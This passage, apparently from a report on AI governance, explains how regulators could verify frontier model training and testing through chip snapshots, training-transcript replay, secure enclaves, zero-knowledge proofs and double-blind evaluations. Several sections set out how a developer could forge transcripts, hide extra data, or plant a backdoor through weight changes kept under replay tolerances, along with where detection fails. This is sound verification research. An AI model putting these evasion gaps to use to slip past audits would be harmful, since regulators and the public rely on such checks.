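*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) extended the idea from ownership to regulation. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022.) A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. Under Shavit's proposal, each chip's built-in software would interrupt the chip's work at random moments, save a copy of its slice and record the copy's hash where the owner can't alter it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and check those chips for signs of physical tampering.

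A hash of one slice reveals little by itself, but the developer would have to supply a training transcript that accounts for it. Because training is nearly deterministic, Shavit thinks it plausible that only the true transcript would lead to those weights, and that a verifier could detect fakes. He rules out repeating the whole run because it would expose the developer's secrets, use as much computing as the original and still not reproduce the weights exactly.

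Shavit worked out how many chips the inspectors would need to sample. The number rises with the size of the owner's stock and falls with the size of the run they want to catch, because a large run leaves traces on more chips. He assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average and a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month of its end. For an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 771 chip inspections a year. Catching one the size of GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take some 24,000. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs of at least twice these sizes, because a snapshot taken before the run passes the limit proves nothing.)

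The scheme is a design, and Shavit lists several problems it leaves open. Companies use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. A verifier dealing with a powerful state may also suspect that the chipmaker has built in a secret way to switch the recording off.

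### Testing for traces of the data

A few months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how to tell whether a transcript is genuine. They imagine a developer that trained on forbidden data and presents a clean dataset in its place. The verifier must be sure that the checkpoints came from the declared data and that no other dataset could have led to the same final weights.

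A forger can start from the weights it wants to explain and work backwards. It might pick "random" starting weights that happen to lie close to the final ones, or invent examples that push the weights in the right direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the developer derive its random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a short random number that lets the developer run the same data more than once. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the forger alters one letter of one example, the seed changes, and with it the starting weights and the entire order, so the forger can't know what weights its invented example will meet.

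Choi and colleagues also found a way to spot invented checkpoints. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The verifier takes a small sample from each segment's data and measures how well each checkpoint predicts it, compared with text that the developer held out of training. In an honest transcript, the advantage is greatest at the checkpoint right after the segment. They saw this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, where it was clearer in larger models. With a 1% sample of the data, their new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the training.

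They then tried to cheat their own tests. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. Filling the gap with a smooth series of artificial checkpoints removed the jump but failed the prediction test, because those checkpoints had not been trained on any data. The test can also flag segments in which a developer may have secretly skipped examples. It gives only an upper limit on the share skipped, so the verifier has to replay a flagged segment to confirm that anything was skipped.

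Secret extra data was harder to find. The verifier can't test for examples it has never seen, and the prediction test showed nothing unusual. Adding 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, moved the weights further than usual in that segment, and replaying it confirmed that something was wrong. But a developer that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape detection. So the method can't establish whether a particular novel was in the training data, or rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user types a certain trigger. A developer might also disguise extra training by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

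Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model learns from scores on its own attempts, so the data don't exist at the start and the developer can't derive a seed from them. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. Leading developers now rely on it heavily, so at best the 2023 tests could cover only part of a current model's training.

### Checking small blocks inside an enclave

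Choi and colleagues assumed that the developer would trust the verifier with its weights and data. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, drop that assumption. Their system, AFTUNE, is for a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the customer's own examples. The company wants to keep the weights secret, while the customer wants to know that the company did all the work and added nothing. To satisfy both, AFTUNE replays pieces of the training in a secure enclave on the company's premises, which reports only whether each piece passed.

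A large model and everything needed to train it won't fit in an enclave, and the one the researchers used had 16 gigabytes of memory. They therefore divide the training into blocks, both by layer and by training step. A model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next, so one block could cover four neighbouring layers over eight steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. Afterwards the customer picks blocks, and the enclave recalculates them from the saved numbers. Each block starts with numbers passed on by its neighbours, so the checks trace back to the original model, whose hash the company published earlier, and to the customer's own data.

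They measured the cost on two language models. The figures are for 2,048 training examples.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

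These figures are for a simple training method. With AdamW, a more common method that keeps extra numbers for every weight, the extra time for the Llama model rose from 21% to 33% at a medium block size. Storage grows with the length of the training. At the rates in the table, a million examples would take between about 64 and 148 terabytes. That is manageable for fine-tuning, but storage would be a heavy burden when training a large model from scratch.

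Enclave time also limits how much the customer can check. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, the Llama run has about 130 blocks, and each takes 48 seconds to verify. Checking 5% of them one after another would take more than five minutes, although the fine-tuning itself took only about one. (Several enclaves can share the work, and they run on ordinary processors, so the graphics processors stay free.)

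If a company skips half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 99% of the time. Poisoned data are harder to find. If a tenth of the examples are malicious and close together, checking a random 20% of the blocks finds them only 36% of the time. Checking just 10% finds them 98% of the time if the customer takes all of those blocks from the places where data enter the model. An attacker who changes a tenth of the weights at a single step escapes detection half the time even if the customer checks half the blocks.

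A regulator couldn't use this system unchanged, because it would get the training data from the developer it is checking. Here the customer supplies the data and can hash them before the company sees them, so the checks start from data the customer trusts. If a developer swaps a dataset before committing to it and then trains faithfully on the substitute, every block will pass, but the model whose training the regulator has verified may not be the one on sale. The regulator would also have to compare the final weights with those in use.

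### How close is close enough?

When a replay ends close to the recorded weights but not exactly on them, someone has to decide whether the difference is innocent. Choi and colleagues compare it with the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖).

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. The double bars stand for distance. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit.

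Suppose honest replays of a segment usually differ by up to 1.5%, and one replay differs by 2% (invented figures). If the limit were 1.5%, the regulator would accuse the developer, who could reply that the replay ran on a different number of chips. If the limit were 3%, the segment would pass, but so would any tampering that changed the result by the same amount. The right limit depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment. The developer knows these best and benefits from a generous limit. The two sides can avoid some disputes by replaying a few trial segments several times before the audit and setting the limit from the spread of the results. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set acceptable ranges.

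Starting every replay from the developer's own checkpoint stops ordinary rounding errors from building up, but it also lets a developer cheat gradually. The developer could change the weights by less than the limit in each of many segments, and every segment would pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small direct changes to the weights, which could plant a backdoor.

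Jin and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do without exceeding the tolerance. The results for training were reassuring, because the smallest weight changes that made their attacks work were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. When they checked a model's answers rather than its training, the result depended on the number format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers often use for speed, harmful changes to the model's internal signals could be as small as rounding errors, so no limit could reliably separate the two. In the 32-bit format, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which made the attacks detectable.

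Exact repetition would end these arguments, since the verifier could compare hashes and wouldn't need a limit. It has become more practical since 2021. AFTUNE already relies on it to rebuild checkpoints the company chose not to save, which requires the same hardware and software both times. Of the four models Jin and colleagues tested, one image model contained operations that don't repeat exactly, so they had to save its checkpoints more often at those points. A regulator could ask developers to use repeatable operations from the start, though it should first find out how much these would slow a large training run.

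### Whose machines run the replay?

If the regulator uses its own machines, it knows that nobody has rigged them. But it needs chips similar to the developer's, which may be scarce or not for sale, and it has to store the weights and data that the developer most wants to protect. Replaying the 300 segments in the Llama example would take 1,000 H100s about 33 days, if each ran at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Using fewer chips than the developer would also split the sums differently and add to the rounding differences.

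If the replay runs on the developer's machines, the developer's secrets stay there, but the developer could fake the results. As a compromise, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together. The verifier then picks a shorter stretch between these checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the stretch is short enough for the verifier to replay alone. If each of the 10,000 Llama segments had 100 steps, a single step would take 200 H100s about eight minutes. A modest government cluster could manage that, but the weights for that step would still have to leave the developer's building.

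Another option is a small cluster that both sides have inspected and physically secured, with no outside connection. The developer brings in the data and weights for the check, and the verifier takes out only the verdict. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building such clusters among the unsolved tasks. They also called for tests to detect code and data written specifically to fool a partial replay, since a secure machine will run a deceptive program exactly as written. An enclave like the one in AFTUNE would remove the need for a separate facility, but both sides would then have to trust the company that made the chip.

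## Can zero-knowledge proofs work at the scale of a frontier model?

Developers can prove single answers from large models, but a proof takes about 40 to 95 times as much computing as the answer. Nobody has proved a large training run from start to finish, and with today's methods that would take far more computing than the training itself. In June 2026, three researchers in Paris proposed proving random samples of a run instead. They think a working version could exist by about mid-2029.

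Such a proof would largely settle the argument over whose machines should replay a training run, because the developer could keep its weights and data on its own machines and the regulator could check the proof on an ordinary processor.

### From a model to a list of equations

To prove a computation, the developer first writes it as equations. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might multiply each input by its weight and add the results. That takes three equations:

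a = w₁ × x₁

b = w₂ × x₂

y = a + b

With weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2 and inputs 5 and 4, a = 3 × 5 = 15, b = −2 × 4 = −8, and the answer is y = 15 + (−8) = 7. The regulator knows the inputs and the answer. The developer proves that it knows values for w₁, w₂, a and b that satisfy all three equations, and that the two weights are the ones in its published commitment. Without the commitment, the developer could pick any weights that give 7. Cryptographers call the hidden values the witness.

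The numbers belong to a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 97, counting starts again at 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13. Arithmetic in a field is exact, so the rounding errors that complicate replay don't arise. But models use fractions, which the developer first has to convert to whole numbers, for example by storing 0.37 as 37 hundredths.

The restart at 0 also lets a prover cheat. For example, 100 and 3 are the same number modulo 97, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Many systems avoid this by using primes about 256 bits long, which leave room for any intermediate result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a much smaller prime, of about 2 billion, because computers handle small numbers faster. It therefore also has to prove that no result exceeded the limit.

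Some steps in a model use exponentials or square roots, which are awkward to write as multiplications and additions. For these steps, the developer commits to a table of every valid input-output pair and proves that each pair it used is in the table.

### How a short proof can cover a long sum

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It arranges them as the values of a formula,

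g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy,

which gives 3, 5, 2 and 7 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then runs like this:

1. The developer adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1, which leaves 8 + x, and sends that expression. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10, so that 8 + x becomes 18. The developer now has to show that g(10, 0) and g(10, 1) add up to 18.
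3. The developer sends g(10, y), which is −7 + 32y. The verifier sets y to 0 and 1, gets −7 and 25, and confirms that they add up to 18.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4, which gives 121. The developer opens its commitment at that single point and shows that g(10, 4) is indeed 121.

If the developer had claimed a total of 20, it would have needed a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x drawn from billions of possibilities would almost certainly give a value that the developer couldn't back up later. Each round halves the remaining problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes only thirty rounds.

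In this plain version, the developer's messages reveal a little about the hidden numbers. A zero-knowledge system masks them with random values.

### Why proving costs so much more than running

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute the slowness of proving partly to the chips. AI chips owe much of their speed to circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Provers work with numbers of 31 to about 256 bits, and until very recently they did not use those circuits.

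The prover also has to account for every intermediate result, which an ordinary run can discard once the next layer has used it. When Solberg's system proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, it committed to 117 billion numbers, of which only 34 billion were weights. The burden is greater in training. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. That is 36 times what an 80-gigabyte chip can hold, so the prover has to work through the model one layer at a time.

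Committing to so much data is slow too. With one common method, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them takes 463 seconds on a fast server processor. Checking a finished proof is faster, usually taking between a few milliseconds and tens of seconds.

### Proofs of a single answer

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2024 a system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one answer from an 81-million-weight version of GPT-2. In the same year, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in just over 13 minutes.

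South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*. A developer publishes a model's score with a proof, and a customer can later challenge the developer to show that the model in use has the same weights as the one tested. They built this with ezkl, a toolkit that converts many types of model into equations. Their examples included small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but Peigné and colleagues put the largest at only about 250,000 weights.

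Provers have improved quickly since then. All the systems in this table ran on a single graphics processor, though not on the same type.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Yes |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53, by the company's account | Yes, by the company's account |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | Yes |
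| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | No |

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable has not published its code or a peer-reviewed paper, and it calls its own figures alpha results.

FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, generates proofs for outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance. The prover spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the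 model with widely used software. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, compared with nine seconds at FlashProve's rate.

These speeds are fast enough for some regulatory tests. Proving the answers to 200 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about half an hour. FlashProve's standard proof checks only one token of the reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. An optional setting checks every token of a longer reply, but less strictly. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents, so proving 200 would cost about $13.

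Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Its proofs reveal some values from inside the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights. FlashProve's researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that its protocol is secure. The faster software that people would normally use has no such guarantee.

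A bigger difficulty for regulators is that both systems produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always give the same answers as the original. Solberg found that the two versions of the Qwen2.5 model ranked the same next token first in 86.3% of cases. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers scored 192 replies that Llama 4 had produced in the ordinary way, and that none matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. A regulator could require the developer to serve the whole-number version to customers. Otherwise, the proof applies to a model that is similar to the one on sale but not identical. On two Qwen3 models, the conversion changed scores in tests of knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points, so the whole-number version may be close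 enough to the original for measuring what a model can do.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to generate proofs for replies exactly as companies serve them, with ordinary rounding and random sampling. Proving one test case on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds, and the argument that the proof hides everything it should is incomplete.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than an answer because the proof must also cover the backward pass, which computes how to correct each weight, and the corrections themselves. Balan and colleagues report that an early system, zkDL, could prove one update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. They add that such proofs can hide the data but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure it is checking. Many developers guard that procedure as closely as their weights.

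VeriLoRA scaled up to much larger models by proving LoRA fine-tuning, a kind of training that needs less computation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Wang, one of those colleagues, also worked on VeriLoRA. At 249 seconds a step, a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove.

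A full training run is far longer. At zkLLM's rate of roughly 15 minutes per forward pass, proving a million passes would take one chip about 28 years. Ten thousand chips could share the work and finish in about a day, but a million passes of 2,048 tokens cover only 2 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 7,000 times as many tokens and has about 30 times as many weights as zkLLM's largest model. The estimate also excludes backward passes.

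The faster provers of 2026 narrow the gap but don't close it. Peigné and colleagues assume that training a model like Llama 3.1 405B costs $100 million. At FlashProve's best ratio of 72 to 1, which nobody has shown for training, proving all of that training would cost about $7 billion. Provers would have to become about a thousand times cheaper to bring this down to 7% of the training cost.

One way around this is to certify only the outcome of training instead of the steps, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does. The auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves that its committed model achieves the claimed result on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for the operations that the system covers. An auditor could use the proof to confirm that a model performs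 as claimed, but not to learn how much computing the training used or whether the developer used forbidden data.

### Proving random samples of a run

The proposal that Peigné and colleagues published in June 2026 does deal with the training steps. It amounts to replay with a proof attached. The developer repeats selected steps on its own machines and then proves to the auditor that the results match the record. The procedure has six parts:

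1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash, h = H(H(spec) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(W₀)). Here spec is a complete description of one training step, R(data) and R(W₀) are the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights, and ∥ means joining the values together. The description itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
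3. During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and each step's hashes join a public chain. The auditor signs the end of a section of the chain before anyone knows which parts of it the auditor will check.
4. An independent device, such as a network tap, hashes the data passing between the machines. Without this outside witness, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.
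5. The auditor names a step, one set of results within it and some random entries. The developer reloads the weights it saved for that step and repeats the work.
6. The developer proves that the requested entries match both the published hashes and, where they crossed the network, the device's record. It also proves that they follow from their inputs by the arithmetic in the secret description.

In the last part, the proof covers the arithmetic the chips performed, including the rounding. The developer splits each 16-bit number into its sign, exponent and digits, all of which are whole numbers, and the proof's equations enforce the chip's rounding rule on them. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 90 equations. The developer wouldn't need a whole-number version of the model, but the original model's training would have to be exactly repeatable.

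The same records could support a legal limit on computing. The description fixes how many FLOP each step uses, so the proofs can carry a running total,

C(t) = C(t − 1) + c,

where c is the FLOP in one step and C(t) the total after t steps. If the total passed a limit that the developer had committed to, it could no longer produce a valid proof. A company could therefore show that a declared run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP without disclosing the model's architecture.

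Peigné and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Nobody has tried it at that scale. Most of the added cost comes from making the training repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5–1.5% with well-optimised software, though a simpler version added 1.6–3.3%. The total leaves out tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across several chips. The settings that make training repeatable currently cut the communication speed it relies on by 64–89%.

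### Why the cost estimates differ so widely

Peigné and colleagues quote a far higher estimate, made by Baker and colleagues in 2025, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by roughly 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

Peigné and colleagues accept that this fairly describes the older systems, which prove every operation. Their own 2–10% figure covers keeping a record that lets an auditor later demand proof of a few operations. It excludes the proofs, which they expect to take a fraction of 1% of the training budget.

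For one matrix multiplication, they give the saving over a proof that repeats the whole calculation as

(m × n ÷ k) × (1,000 ÷ 90),

where m × n is the number of entries in the result and k is the number that the auditor checks. A general-purpose proof program needs about 1,000 steps to imitate one multiplication and addition, compared with 90 equations in their purpose-built version. If the result has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns and the auditor checks 4,605 entries, the saving is about 162,000. The better equations account for a factor of only 11, while sampling accounts for more than 14,000. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, got a similar benefit from sampling when checking single answers, cutting the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

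Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is only about 10⁻²⁰. But if one entry in a million is false, the same checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding any. The auditor samples the steps as well, so a single false step among thousands will probably go unchecked. Like ordinary replay, the method is good at exposing a developer that trained on a different dataset or with a much larger model, but poor at finding a small change that plants a backdoor.

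The low and high estimates are compatible, because Peigné and colleagues have found a statement that takes less computation to prove. It is probably the right statement for a limit on computing, because a developer can't hide a large amount of extra training in a handful of false entries.

### What has to go right by 2029

Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems and regard three as critical. One is writing a repeatable version of the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) that slows training by less than 5%. Another is working out how the data on the network cables correspond to the numbers in the model.

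The riskiest of the three is proving a backward pass for a network with at least a million weights, which Peigné and colleagues say nobody has done. They presumably mean that nobody has done it in the chips' own arithmetic, since zkDL and VeriLoRA had already proved backward passes in whole numbers. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol, so 36 months looks to me like a target rather than a forecast.

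An honest developer could fail the check, because chips occasionally make arithmetic errors without reporting them, and in a proof of exact arithmetic such an error looks the same as tampering. Telling the two apart is another of the thirteen problems.

A regulator could first require the scheme's advance commitments, saved weights and hashes of each step, then add the proofs if they become practical. These records would be useful for ordinary replay even without a proof.

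### Which models the proposal covers

The proposal covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, but it dates from 2024. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which Peigné and colleagues also place at the frontier, are mixture-of-experts models, so the proposal excludes them. This exclusion may be temporary, because FlashProve has shown that proving single answers from such a model is feasible. Training, however, adds the problem of tracking which machines process each token.

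The check also doesn't cover training across several data centres or the traffic between chips within one machine, which the outside witness can't see. A developer that wanted to avoid the check could spread more of its work across data centres or keep more of it within single machines, so a regulator would need rules about how companies arrange training as well as a proof system.

The exclusion of reinforcement learning matters most for today's rules, because the European threshold counts later training as well as pre-training. Peigné and colleagues defend starting with pre-training because it is still the largest single block of computing and every later version of a model builds on it. But a developer could prove that it used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, then use another 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning and pass the 10²⁵ threshold without invalidating the proof.

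## Can an evaluator test a secret model with secret questions?

An evaluator can test a secret model with secret questions if the model fits on one machine and both sides trust the hardware. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partner organisations announced that outside evaluators had tested a commercial Google model without seeing its weights, using questions that Google could not read. Researchers call this a double-blind evaluation. The partners have not yet tried it on a model that needs several machines, or on an agent that uses tools.

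A zero-knowledge proof by itself hides the weights from the evaluator, but the developer still sees all the questions because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. A double-blind evaluation combines the weights and the questions only inside a secure enclave.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

A high score means little if the model saw the questions in training. Some developers may cheat, but questions also get into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Google's pilot, cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models examined. It also cites later work in which leaks raised scores more for larger models.

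Governments have the same worry. Scale AI, a data company, recently wrote a 600-question chemistry test with the US government's centre for testing models. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has already run about 30 leading models on the questions. If it used the developers' APIs, those developers have received the questions in readable form.

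Evaluators who test a model through an API usually rely on a contract, or on the developer's promise not to log their questions. Even a developer that means to keep its promise may train a later model on the questions by mistake. Evaluators rarely receive the model's weights instead, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has been given unencrypted frontier weights just to keep its questions secret.

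A trusted third party could instead hold both the model and the questions. NIST, the US standards institute, has launched a program that tests AI models on unseen data in a closed-off environment. Organisations can submit original datasets to learn how leading models perform, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement needs no special chips, but both sides have to trust NIST's staff and computers. A developer that won't give its weights to a regulator is unlikely to give them to NIST.

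### How the test runs

Suppose a developer and a government institute agree to test a new model for help with chemical weapons. Based on the procedures in the 2024 and 2026 pilots, the test could run like this:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the machine off, but it can't see what is inside.
2. Each side supplies a mock version of its secret. The developer provides a dummy model that takes and returns text in the same format as the real one, and the institute provides a few made-up questions. A researcher uses these to write the test program.
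3. Both sides read the program and the rules on who receives which results. The enclave will run only code that both have approved.
4. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it. The request includes a fresh random number that the reply must repeat, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the institute sends its encrypted questions.
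6. The program puts the questions to the model and sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients.
7. The enclave shuts down. The chip encrypted everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it now destroys, so nobody can read whatever is left on the machine.

Steps 3 and 4 matter most. An enclave keeps the machine's operator out, but doesn't stop a program inside from sending the questions to the developer. The institute therefore has to know exactly which software is running, including the operating system. An ordinary operating system may let an administrator log in remotely and change the program after the attestation has been sent. An enclave needs a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen.

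A hash is useful here only if the institute knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, where the publisher releases the source code and anyone who compiles it gets the same file, with the same hash. If the publisher has substituted something else, one honest outsider can expose it by rebuilding the software and reporting the mismatch.

Reading each other's code creates a new problem, because the code that runs a model can be a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive lines. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an agreed list, such as those that add or multiply matrices. None of these functions can open a network connection, so the institute knows that the hidden code can't leak its questions, even without knowing how the code works.

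The two sides also have to agree on how much information leaves the enclave. A program inside it can mark the answers and release only a score, which works well for multiple-choice questions. Longer answers may need a human marker. In Google's pilot, staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, decrypted and marked the model's answers. They saw the answers in full, as any chatbot customer does, but Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. Audits that need more than answers, such as a look at the model's internal workings, require a different arrangement.

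### Three trials

The first trial, in 2024, used nothing secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, a small public model, took the place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from a public biology dataset took the place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud, so neither side owned the machine.

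Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. With real weights, security staff and lawyers would presumably take much longer than half an hour. Participants found the process showed them too much technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock a browser displays for a secure page.

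*Attestable Audits*, the 2025 project at Cambridge, measured the computing cost. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. This type of enclave had only ordinary processors and limited memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

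| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers in a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that its audits cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but the prices in the table give that ratio for the ordinary processor *without* an enclave (2.61 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 22). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price. At the enclave's speed, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU.

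A second problem is that a compressed model can score lower than the original. The compressed model did about as well inside the enclave as outside it, but in both settings it scored well below the 16-bit model on the knowledge test. A regulator that relied on the enclave's result would have underestimated what the full model knew. The Cambridge protocol can compress the model inside an enclave and sign a statement that links the hashes of the two versions. The statement proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the original would get the same score.

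The 2026 trial was the first of the three with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) then ran its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

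The enclave combined one 80-gigabyte H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the 2024 pilot had not reached the central goal of having two organisations trust enclaves with their actual secrets. The new pilot did, although calling the model "frontier-class" is generous, since it ran on a single chip.

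Trask and colleagues don't report scores, the number of prompts or running times, so readers can't tell how safe Gemini was or how long such a test takes. As in 2024, the main bottleneck was people's work rather than computing, this time on legal agreements and code review. All the paper's authors belong to organisations that took part, so an outside assessment would be valuable.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that MLCommons uses the same Google service to test medical AI models on hospital data, with patients' records in place of secret questions.

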